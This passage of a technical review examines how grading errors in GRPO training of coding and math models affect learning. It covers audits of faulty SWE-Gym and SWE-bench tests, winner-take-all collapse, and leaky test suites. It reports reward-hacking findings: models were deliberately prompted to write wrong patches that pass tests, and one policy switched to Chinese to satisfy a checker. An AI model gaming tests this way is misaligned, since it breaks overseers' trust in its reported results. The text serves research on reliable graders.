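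Without errors, the average reward on 90 held-out problems was 0.890 late in training. It stayed within one point of that when the system inverted up to 20% of groups. It was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and much lower from 40% on. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

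Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability e, the average update is (1 − 2e) times the clean one, so it has the same direction as long as e is below 0.5. An error in one program's result instead changes the ranking within the group. The table gives the reward on held-out problems at the end of training when the system inverted 10% of results.

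| What the system inverted | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results across a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

All four kinds of error change a program's expected reward by the same amount, but the resulting drop in performance ranges from zero to about five points. Several rows are based on only one or two runs, so the order of the rows is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that the error rate alone is a poor predictor of the drop.

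Experiments in mathematics show a similar but limited tolerance for reward errors. Gupta and Joshi report that inverting the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a rate of 30%, although J was then 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts slow learning. In other experiments, independent random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short trial. How much error a run can tolerate therefore depends on the model and the algorithm as well as the grader.

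Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached a peak reward of 0.871 on the real tests, compared with 0.900 when it was trained on the tests themselves. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of what the real tests passed. The smaller one failed because a larger share of what it accepted was wrong, not because it was too strict.

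That comparison has one run per judge, and the judges differ in more than how much they accept. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a rising reward means training is going well, particularly since an error that the policy can learn to trigger is more dangerous than a random one.

### One correct solution crowds out the others

Rad and colleagues also track the different types of correct program. Suppose the policy writes a loop 30% of the time, a call to `max` 20% of the time and a wrong program 50% of the time, and the grader makes no mistakes. Both correct programs receive an average advantage of +1, but training reinforces the loop more often because the policy writes it more often. In one step, the model's internal score for the loop rises by 0.30η and its score for the call to `max` rises by 0.20η.

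Let yᵢ be the share of type i among the correct programs. Here the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. They change according to

change in yᵢ = κ × yᵢ × (yᵢ − S), where S = y₁² + y₂² + …

and κ is positive whenever J is. In the example S is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The loop's share lies above this threshold and grows, while the share of the call to `max` lies below it and shrinks. S then rises as the loop pulls ahead. Solving the equations for this case, with a single type of wrong program, gives the following path.

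| Loop | Call to `max` | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 48% | 27% | 25% |
| 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.2% |

At first the call to `max` becomes more common, because both correct programs take probability from the wrong one. Later it loses probability to the loop and eventually disappears. Rad and colleagues call this "winner-take-all". The loss of variety is slow. The training between the third and fourth rows takes more than three times as long as all the training before it, so a run that stops once the policy is usually right would keep much of its variety.

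Accepting more solutions therefore changes which one the model can settle on, but it still settles on one. If the grader accepted only the call to `max`, the model would settle on that program even though it writes it less often at first. If the grader accepts both programs, the result depends on the starting model's habits, and nothing in the reward favors the clearer or faster program. Rewards for sets of solutions are meant to correct this.

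The winner-take-all result is less secure than the result about J, because it depends on how an update moves probabilities. Rad and colleagues also describe an update that multiplies each program's probability by a factor based only on its advantage. The probabilities of the loop and the call to `max` would then grow by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at 60 to 40. A real language model shares its weights across programs and tasks, so neither update describes its behavior exactly. The Python experiment doesn't settle the question, since it measured accuracy and not variety.

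In practice, responses tend to become less varied during training. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, sampled eight responses to each coding problem and measured variety by how many of the four-token sequences in them were distinct. At a fixed sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the samples are), variety fell and then leveled off. When a low temperature made variety start below the level where it usually settled, it kept falling and training failed.

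A run with a standard KL penalty and ordinary clipping also lost variety, and its accuracy rose and then declined. Removing the penalty and raising the upper clipping limit kept variety and accuracy up for longer, though Li and colleagues changed the two settings together. Lost variety and failed training occurred together in these runs, but the runs don't establish which caused the other.

### How much weight each accepted program gets

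Researchers worried about the same rich-get-richer pattern before GRPO existed. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained models to turn instructions into short programs. A typical instruction is for a man in a yellow hat to move to the left of a woman in blue. The training data contained the scene before and after each instruction but not the program. On average, at least 1,600 programs produced the right final scene for each instruction, nearly all of them for the wrong reason. One such program selects the person in the red shirt, who happens to be the man in the yellow hat.

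Guu and colleagues compared rules for dividing the update among the programs that earn the reward. The basic form of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, weights each program by its current probability. Maximum marginal likelihood increases the logarithm of the rewarded programs' total probability, which weights each program by its share of that total. Their own "meritocratic" rule raises these shares to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescales them to sum to 1. When β is 0, every rewarded program gets the same weight.

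The table applies the rules to two tasks. On the easier one, the policy writes two accepted programs with probabilities of 30% and 20%. On the harder one, the probabilities are 0.3% and 0.2%.

| Rule | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.003 and 0.002 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Meritocratic, β = 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

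Marginal likelihood keeps hard tasks contributing to training, but it still favors the likelier program within each task. If one accepted program is 100 times likelier than another, it gets about 99% of their combined weight. GRPO has the same imbalance within a task because the likelier program appears more often in the sampled group. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) describes an even more lopsided rule that uses only the highest-scoring program with the right output, so training again has a single reference solution, but the model picks it.

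Guu and colleagues tested the weightings in three domains with the same search method. The figures are the percentage of test cases that ended in the right state after five instructions.

| Weighting | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Marginal likelihood | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Meritocratic, β = 0.25 | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| Meritocratic, β = 0 | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

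Policy gradient performs better than the first row suggests. With its usual random sampling and some forced exploration, it reached 44.6%, 37.3% and 33.9%. Equal weights helped considerably in Scene and hurt in Tangrams. In Alchemy they made little difference to final accuracy, but training reached a good level in half the time. Tangrams allows only one way to refer to an object, by its position, which may be why spreading the weight was less useful there.

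In one training example from Scene, marginal likelihood with ordinary search put 89% of its probability on a program that reached the right state for the wrong reason. The full method, with equal weights and a more random search, gave its most likely program 12% and kept some probability on several correct ones. The most likely accepted program comes to dominate whether or not it is correct, so keeping several programs gives some protection against a grader's false positives. Guu and colleagues suggest starting with equal weights and moving toward marginal likelihood as the policy becomes more trustworthy.

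### When the grader always rejects one style

The theory about J assumes that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether a program is correct. Real graders often break this assumption. For example, a test that requires the exact wording of an error message always rejects correct patches that word it differently. So a false-negative rate measured on human solutions may be far from the rate on a particular policy's solutions.

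Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program in style A, rejects every correct program in style B, and accepts 10% of wrong programs. If 70% of the correct human solutions use style A, the measured J is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which looks good. But for a policy whose correct programs are all in style B, J is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. In the Python experiment, the model lost nearly all its ability at that value.

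A policy that occasionally writes style A is in a better position, but it can still get worse before it improves. Suppose it writes A 3% of the time, B 27% and a wrong program 70%. The average reward is 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10, the same as the reward for a wrong program, so wrong programs have an advantage of zero, A has a large positive one and B a small negative one. Under Rad and colleagues' update rule, the first step lowers the probability of B by more than five times as much as it raises that of A, and the difference goes to wrong programs. Style A should eventually dominate because it earns the highest reward, but with small groups the policy may go many updates without sampling it.

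Gupta and Joshi note that errors of this kind have no theory comparable to the one for random errors, but they cite experiments. When a checker wrongly rejected all correct answers in one domain, learning plateaued. When a checker rejected answers in English, the reward recovered only because the policy learned to answer in Chinese, a change unrelated to correctness.

Li and colleagues' *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* found that test accuracy rose faster and further when they trained with their more tolerant evaluator than with LiveCodeBench's, which requires outputs to match exactly. The difference was largest early in training. Their evaluator tries six or seven comparisons in turn, converts between lists, tuples and sets, and allows small rounding differences. A tolerant evaluator also reports a higher accuracy for the same model, so the comparison is convincing only if the same evaluator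 scored both runs. Treating a list as a set could also mean accepting a program that returns items in the wrong order.

### Collapses with the same tests

A run can also collapse for reasons that have little to do with which solutions its tests accept. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on just 160 repository tasks, all of which it had already solved at least once in four attempts. An agent should be able to memorize so few tasks if the training setup works, so the experiment was a stress test of the setup, not a measure of general ability.

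Two public training recipes reached about 70% reward and then became unstable. The table shows the results of each step as Liu and colleagues repaired one of them, Prime-RL. An epoch is one pass through the 160 tasks.

| Setup | Reward | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | About 70% | By epoch 11 |
| No reward for invalid rollouts | Plateau at 74.5% | From epoch 42 |
| Also checks the raw output | About 80%, peak of 87.3% | None |
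| Also corrects the training system | 95.8% in epochs 200–230 | None |

The original recipe failed because the surrounding software answered the agent's malformed commands with a hint and let it continue. If the final patch passed the tests, every token in the rollout earned a positive advantage, including those in the malformed commands. Liu and colleagues responded by ending a rollout with a reward of zero when the agent wrote a malformed command, repeated a command, or ran out of turns. They also required the agent to submit its work explicitly.

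The check delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, because the software that reads the agent's commands silently repaired some malformed output before the check ran. Six of 13 kinds of malformed output still got through. Checking the raw text before any repair stopped the collapses.

The remaining problems came from running several processes at once. Some processors generated rollouts while others updated the policy, so one rollout could span several versions of the model. The two groups also calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token because they rounded numbers differently. Liu and colleagues aligned the arithmetic and rebuilt the stored intermediate results after each update. They also divided the work more evenly, which cut the number of rollouts discarded as out of date from 27 per update to 0.8. Even with these repairs, the original recipe and the version with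 the first set of rules still collapsed without the raw-output check.

The unit tests accepted the same patches throughout, yet the outcome ranged from collapse to almost complete success. Training stability is therefore poor evidence of whether a grader accepts too many solutions, too few, or the right ones.

The format rules did narrow the set of accepted solutions, because a good patch no longer earned a reward if the agent had reached it through malformed commands. Strict rules about the form of a rollout stabilized training here, but a designer can enforce them and still accept any patch that fixes the bug.

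A later, longer run by Liu and colleagues gives another reason to distrust the reward curve. They removed a task from training once all eight rollouts in a group solved it, and counted it as solved from then on. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified after 250 updates and lost 8.6 points over the next 200, while the adjusted training reward fell by only 3.4%. When they retested the model on the removed tasks, its average reward had dropped from about 0.95 at update 350 to 0.85 at update 500. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks with the same settings forgot almost nothing, so the grader can't explain the difference.

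To show whether accepting more solutions makes training more or less stable, an experiment would have to change only the grader, continue training well past the early gains, and measure accuracy on separate tests.

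## Does accepting more solutions save training samples?

Rollouts cost the same to generate whether or not GRPO can learn from them, so silent groups waste samples. The chance that a group of G rollouts carries gradient is the complement of Bay and Yearick's formula for silent groups:

1 − qᴳ − (1 − q)ᴳ

Here q is the chance that a rollout earns the reward, which depends on both the policy and the grader. Suppose 10% of a policy's rollouts are correct. If the grader accepts all of them and nothing else, q is 0.10. If it accepts only 40% of them, q is 0.04. The table shows the share of groups of eight rollouts that produce a gradient under each grader.

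| Correct rollouts | All correct ones accepted | Two in five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 6% |
| 10% | 57% | 28% |
| 25% | 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% | 83% |
| 90% | 57% | 97% |

On hard tasks, accepting every correct program at least doubles the number of useful groups. When 10% of the sampled programs are correct, a strict grader would need groups of 21 to do as well as a grader that accepts every correct program does with groups of eight.

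The pattern reverses in the last row, where the policy is nearly always right. The strict grader produces more gradient-carrying groups there because it marks correct programs as failures. About five in six of the programs it rejects are correct. The number of gradient-carrying groups therefore shows how often GRPO can learn, but not whether it learns the right thing.

Larger groups help less in practice than the single-task formula suggests. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, trained a small model on 37,970 mathematics problems and found that 62% of groups were silent with four rollouts each, 48% with eight and 31% with 32. Most silent groups came from problems that the model almost never or almost always solved.

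Some systems use dynamic sampling, which continues until a group contains at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1 / (q(1 − q)) − 1 rollouts on average, or about 10 when q is 0.10 and 25 when q is 0.04. The strict grader still needs about two and a half times as many rollouts, but a chart of accuracy against training steps doesn't show this difference because it counts only updates.

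### An audit of SWE-Gym

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real tests reject correct solutions by auditing SWE-Gym, a public collection of GitHub tasks. SWE-Gym's builders had checked the hidden tests only against the original code and the developers' fix.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, audited the fail-to-pass tests one assertion at a time. An assertion is a single check, such as a requirement that a function return 9. For each one, the models read the issue, the test, the developers' fix and the relevant code, and judged whether the assertion might reject a correct patch. They had no data on how often any model had solved the task. Requiring a detail that a programmer could infer from the repository, such as a naming convention, did not count as a fault.

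When either model flagged an assertion, Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent built on each model write an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix in the flagged detail, and then run the tests on it. They counted a task as faulty only if a flagged assertion rejected an alternative fix that the model that wrote it rated as a reasonable reading of the issue. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models gave different or uncertain verdicts, each model also reviewed the other's fix and the two debated, which cleared 171 of the tasks.

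Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. Both models upheld the verdict on 963 of these tasks. In 810 of those 963, the two alternative fixes failed the same test. In about half of the faulty tasks, the tests required behavior that was not requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices were each a problem in about a fifth of the faulty tasks.

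Running the alternative fix proves that the tests reject it, but whether the fix is reasonable is a matter of opinion. Two of the researchers examined 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts. Both agreed that the issue and repository left the detail open in 33 cases. These were all eight assertions from tasks that the model being trained never solved, but only 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. The 55% may therefore be somewhat high. The audit seems to have missed few faults, since a second check of 79 cleared tasks found two.

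The faults were concentrated in the tasks that seemed hardest. Zhang and colleagues drew a training sample of 512 original tasks and had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large under every definition. These figures exclude faulty tasks that the researchers later repaired by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Including those tasks gives 83% and 28%. Counting only the unrepaired faults that both models upheld gives 68% and 13%. Separate human labels for the wider pool of tasks give 61% and 21%.

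### The same fault in other collections

Human screening does not remove the problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description did not mention.

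One faulty task asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names, so a fix without a function of that name fails before any test can run. In another task, the tests cover three bugs that the developers fixed at once, but the description mentions only one of them.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model often failed. Even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, about 16% of SWE-bench Verified would be faulty.

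Such tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled when Django, a web framework, had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Of the 731 public tasks, a review by AI agents and researchers identified 200 as broken, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Not all of the broken tasks reject correct solutions. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the issue the engineers named most often was tests that check too little.

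Audits of other training data support the same conclusion, though the rates differ. The Qwen Team (2026) found in *The Verification Horizon* that low-quality tasks, with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them, were much more common among tasks its model never solved. Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 tasks from three collections. On 1,233 of them (7%), the tests required behavior that wasn't mentioned in the issue, and on another 4,028 (23%), the tests were too restrictive or didn't match the task.

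### What GRPO learns from a faulty test

One SWE-Gym task is to deprecate a way of calling the function `read_json` in pandas, a data-analysis library. The issue doesn't include the text of the warning that users should see, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact wording.

Zhang and colleagues examined one group of eight rollouts in which every patch added a warning. Two patches reproduced the developers' wording and passed. Four others failed only the test that checks this wording. The two that passed therefore have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. If the grader had ignored the wording, six patches would have passed with an advantage of +0.58, and the other two would have had −1.73.

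The group produces a gradient either way, and its rewards have the same spread. The strict test wastes no rollouts here by the usual count, but it pushes the model toward guessing the developers' phrasing. Across six groups on this task, 15 patches failed only this test, and 11 of them passed once the researchers removed the wording check.

Other faulty tests do waste rollouts. One task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, is to make a function return its results in pages. But one test also requires this of a second function, which the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 rollouts in five groups, 30 failed only that test. Four groups gave no training signal because all the rollouts in each group received the same reward. In the fifth, the only rewarded patch was the one that also changed the second function.

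Zhang and colleagues counted both effects across 3,840 groups from three training runs on the original tasks. Faulty tasks that the model had never solved made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups that produced a gradient. Faulty tasks that it sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups that produced a gradient.

To see how many rejected patches would pass without the flagged assertions, the researchers removed them and reran the tests. They could do this fully for 29 of the 142 faulty tasks. On these, 31% of the patches that had earned no reward now passed. Of the 76 groups in which every patch had failed, 35 now had at least one passing patch. These groups would have produced a gradient, except for any in which every patch now passed. Removing an assertion may also let some wrong patches pass, so this is a rough estimate of what a better grader would recover.

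The same runs give an upper limit on the saving. No rollout earned a reward in 20.7% of all groups, and about 69% of those groups were on faulty tasks. If better tests had made all of these faulty-task groups useful, the share of groups that produced a gradient would have risen from 61.6% to about 76%, and getting the same number of useful groups would have taken roughly a fifth fewer rollouts. The potential saving is probably larger on unselected data, because never-solved tasks made up 54% of the original pool but the researchers limited them to 15% of the sample.

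### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks. One was the original sample. Another contained only tasks that had passed the audit, some after repair, and matched the first in difficulty. A third applied a pass-rate filter, which selects tasks by how often the model solves them. It replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in the original sample with others that the model sometimes solved. (A fourth set added tests against wrong patches.)

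Each run used 10,240 rollouts, and the table shows averages over three runs per set. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt, on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from a revised version of SWE-bench Pro.

| Training set | Groups with gradient | Training reward | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 61.6% | 52.1% | 60.2 | 53.5 |
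| Original, filtered by pass rate | 70.8% | 60.6% | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 65.9% | 57.8% | 62.6 | 56.2 |

With task sets of equal size and difficulty, training on the audited tasks produced scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than training on the original tasks. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged across the two benchmarks, every run on the audited tasks gained more than every run on the original ones.

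The number of useful groups does not explain which set worked best. The filtered set had the most gradient-carrying groups, the highest training reward and easier tasks, but its average gain over the untrained model was 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the original set and 3.9 for the audited one.

The filter missed the faulty tasks that most affected training. Dropping never-solved tasks removed 40% of the faulty tasks in the original sample, but those tasks had supplied only 4% of the gradient-carrying groups that came from faulty tasks. The remaining faulty tasks, such as the pandas task, still supplied about a fifth of the gradient-carrying groups in the filtered set.

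The audited set also kept some hard tasks that the filter would have discarded. Its never-solved tasks, which had passed the audit, supplied 6.9% of its gradient-carrying groups, compared with 2.6% for never-solved tasks in the original set. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of keeping these tasks from the benefit of removing misleading ones.

The filter's poor result depends heavily on one run, which ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, above the original set's. The audited set's lead over the filtered set is more secure, because it remains at least 1.6 points whichever single run is left out.

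The gain from audited tasks came in the second half of training. On 100 separate tasks, models trained on the original and audited sets scored about the same for the first 40 of 80 steps. The model trained on the original set then declined, finishing at 48.0% after a peak of 52.5% at step 30, while the model trained on the audited set finished at 53.0%. Audited tasks let the model keep benefiting from rollouts that would otherwise have made it worse, but did not bring it to a given score much sooner.

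This mainly tested the effect of replacing faulty tasks, not of accepting more solutions to the same ones. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had an issue repaired, and almost all the tests were unchanged. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with checkers kept the problems fixed, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of accepting more solutions.

### When choosing tasks by pass rate helps

Pass-rate filters have worked better in mathematics. Koyluoglu dropped the problems that Qwen3-1.7B had solved in none or all of eight attempts. The share of silent groups fell from 46% to 18%, and accuracy after training rose from 40.2% to 41.2%. The filter had more silent groups to remove than in the SWE-Gym sample, where it raised the share of useful groups by only nine percentage points.

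A fixed filter can't adapt as the model improves. Koyluoglu's method sorts problems by difficulty, tracks which levels currently produce mixed rewards and draws most problems from those. On Python problems graded by unit tests, it raised the share of rollouts in groups that produce a gradient from 37% to 77%, and it matched random selection's best accuracy with 63% as many rollouts.

Koyluoglu compared the method with random selection under ten ways of dividing rollouts among mathematics problems, and found no correlation between the share of silent groups removed and the gain in accuracy. In one setting the method removed 55% of silent groups and accuracy fell by 1.4 points, while in another it removed 56.5% and accuracy rose by 2.1 points.

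A grader that accepts more correct solutions can produce mixed rewards on a task that had none, which task selection can't do because it only moves rollouts to tasks that already produce mixed rewards.

### Recovering rejected answers in mathematics

*TinyV* tests this second approach in mathematics, where a rule-based grader compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Such a grader may reject "84/13 days" because the stored answer is 6.46. In a large collection of problems, the grader rejected 226,000 responses, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct.

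Early in GRPO training with groups of eight responses, the rule-based grader found no correct answer for 50% of the questions. Language models that reviewed the same responses found none for 35%. The difference in useful groups between the two grading methods shrank later in training.

The proposed remedy is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. The table gives the final accuracy of two policies, each trained with and without the recheck.

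| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | With recheck | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | With recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Accuracy also rose faster during training with the recheck. But most of the final gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of questions chosen because rules tend to misjudge their answers. The average gain on the other three benchmarks was 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. The training questions also favored the recheck, because the rules had rejected correct answers to all 5,000 of them. An ordinary mixture of questions would contain fewer wrongly rejected answers for the recheck to recover.

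*TinyV* also includes a proof that false negatives reduce how far each GRPO update moves the policy. A larger movement is not necessarily better, so the accuracy results are stronger evidence of faster learning than the proof.

### Fewer rollouts or less computing?

A grader that makes more groups useful may also take longer to run. If generating a rollout costs c, grading it costs g, and a share u of groups carry gradient, the cost of one useful group is

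G × (c + g) / u

In the example where 10% of rollouts are correct, accepting all the correct ones instead of two in five roughly doubles u. The change therefore saves compute only if the better grader less than doubles the total compute needed to generate and grade a rollout.

The recheck in *TinyV* easily meets that condition, because it added 6% to the time per training step. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict reached similar accuracy, but training a policy with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. Both versions used the same number of rollouts per question, so a comparison by rollouts alone would not show the difference in training time.

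Rollouts also vary in the resources they use, especially for agents that run commands or search the web. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, runs of 10,240 rollouts took from 168 to 401 GPU-hours. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) therefore counts tool calls when it trains a model to answer questions by searching. Its method of choosing questions used 32.7% fewer tool calls than dynamic sampling, and 29.6% fewer rollouts on a mathematics task.

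Preparing the training problems can take substantial computation and money before training begins. To sort the mathematics problems by difficulty, Koyluoglu generated 303,760 rollouts, 19 times the 16,000 in a typical training run. That much computation makes sense only if many training runs use the results. The SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per task, or about $2,900 for the 2,265 tasks that entered it, excluding the GPT agents' runs. A cheaper audit may be possible, since GPT-6.1 Sol's initial rating, made without running any code, matched the final verdict on 95% of tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on tasks selected that way.

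The rest of the training setup can matter more than any of these savings. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the original issues and tests of another collection, R2E-Gym, and it reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified. FrogNano, which starts from the same model and creates new tasks during training, reached 61.5% after about six times as many rollouts. The comparison is approximate because the two systems used different agent software, which also affects scores.

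## What happens when tests let wrong programs pass?

Tests can also make the opposite mistake and reward a wrong program, even one that wasn't written to exploit them. Suppose the policy writes a program that finds the largest number in a list by starting from 0 and keeping any larger number it meets. The program correctly returns 9 for [3, 9, 4], but for [−5, −2] it returns 0. If no test contains a list of only negative numbers, the program earns full reward every time the policy writes it, so these errors don't cancel out over a training run as random grading errors partly do.

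A high pass rate on weak tests doesn't show whether a model is cheating. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a small model, Qwen 3 4B, did well on tasks with inadequate tests because the tests didn't catch the edge cases its honest programs missed.

### How often wrong programs pass

One way to find gaps in tests is to try to write wrong patches that pass them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to do this, and it succeeded on 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%). Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, succeeded on 57.8% of tasks when it could see 30 lines of the reference fix and on 32.0% when it couldn't. On R2E-Gym, Sonnet 4 succeeded on between two and four of 16 tasks. The exact number is uncertain because Rajan had not stored the patches.

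The samples are small, and the SWE-bench tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories. Overcounting is also easy. The first version of the audit reported 14 tasks, but on three of them the only patches that passed were equivalent to the reference fix. Counting only errors on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the rate from 22.4% to 8.2%.

Because attacks show only what the tests allow, and training depends on what a policy actually writes, Rajan also checked patches that had already earned a reward in public training data. The share that were wrong was 5.4% in one collection, 6.9% in another, and 2.3% (nine of 384) in a third, from Nvidia. Seven of those nine patches fixed only part of the problem or broke something else. For the other two, the tests covered only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so even a patch that ignored the issue would pass.

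Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate in SWE-Gym. They collected 1,854 different patches written by the untrained Qwen3.5-9B that passed the tests of audited tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models called it incorrect and a script confirmed the error. The script had to produce the same output for the original code and the developers' fix but a different output for the patch, which showed that the patch had changed something it should have left alone. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong, and another 37.3% remained undetermined. One wrong patch to pandas ignored an option called `into`.

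The rule misses incomplete fixes, so the true rate could be higher. However, when two of the researchers examined 15 patches that the audit had counted as wrong, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed that 12 were.

Audits can report very different rates of wrong patches among those that pass the tests because they define "wrong" differently. On the benchmark DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, or 0.9%, and cites another audit that rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but Rajan also counted a patch as wrong only if it failed a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed.

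At every level of difficulty, between 19% and 36% of passing patches were wrong, so choosing tasks by pass rate can't remove these errors. SWE-Gym's rejections of correct patches, by contrast, were not common at every level.

### Training on leaky tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how these gaps in the tests affect training. (This is not the Zhang who led the SWE-Gym audit.) Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before collecting the data.

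Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. One arm, the leaky one, rewarded programs for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task. The hardened arm replaced these with about 105 automatically generated tests per task from MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with the same tasks and settings. Zhang then evaluated both arms on 292 other tasks from MBPP and HumanEval, always with the larger sets of tests.

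The arm trained with leaky tests, which let some wrong programs pass, received 8.37 points more reward during training than the arm trained with hardened tests. On the held-out tasks, however, the hardened arm scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap below 1.5 points as acceptably small.

The extra reward came from easier grading. About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the additional tests. When Zhang applied both sets of tests to the leaky arm's training programs, 50.0% passed both, while 50.4% of the hardened arm's programs passed the additional tests. The two policies performed about equally well even on their training tasks.

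A program can fail the additional tests and still be correct, because those tests have faults too. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them, using written rules that a person had approved. Only 47.57% contained real bugs, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others failed because a test rejected correct code, used an invalid input, expected a different convention or hit a resource limit. The estimate was initially 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. When the experiment was repeated with two other small models, 45.37% and 62.78% of these programs contained real bugs.

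Multiplying the two shares suggests that about 7% of the rewarded programs in the main experiment contained real bugs, so the experiment tests fairly mild leakage. It also compares two imperfect graders, since some correct programs in the hardened arm received no reward.

Both arms gained only about two points over the untrained model on the held-out tasks, which makes the small gap between them less reassuring. A true gap of 0.75 points, near the top of the interval, would be more than a third of that gain.

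Zhang also looked separately at the 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests had let wrong programs through. On those tasks, the hardened arm finished 1.60 points ahead of the leaky arm, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the difference, and in one of the repeats the leaky arm led on such tasks by 1.39 points. Zhang treats this result as exploratory.

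### Did the policy learn to use the gaps?

Zhang argues that the tests that accepted wrong programs merely selected errors the model was already making, and did not lead it to write more of those programs.

The timing supports this view. In the main experiment, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests in the first quarter of training, and 15.2% failed them in the last. Zhang also trained the two other models for 800 steps, with three runs per arm, and again found no growth in the share of groups in which every rewarded program was wrong. This result is fairly convincing for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, where the statistical test was sensitive enough, but less so for Llama 3.2 1B, where the test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points nearly two-thirds of the time.

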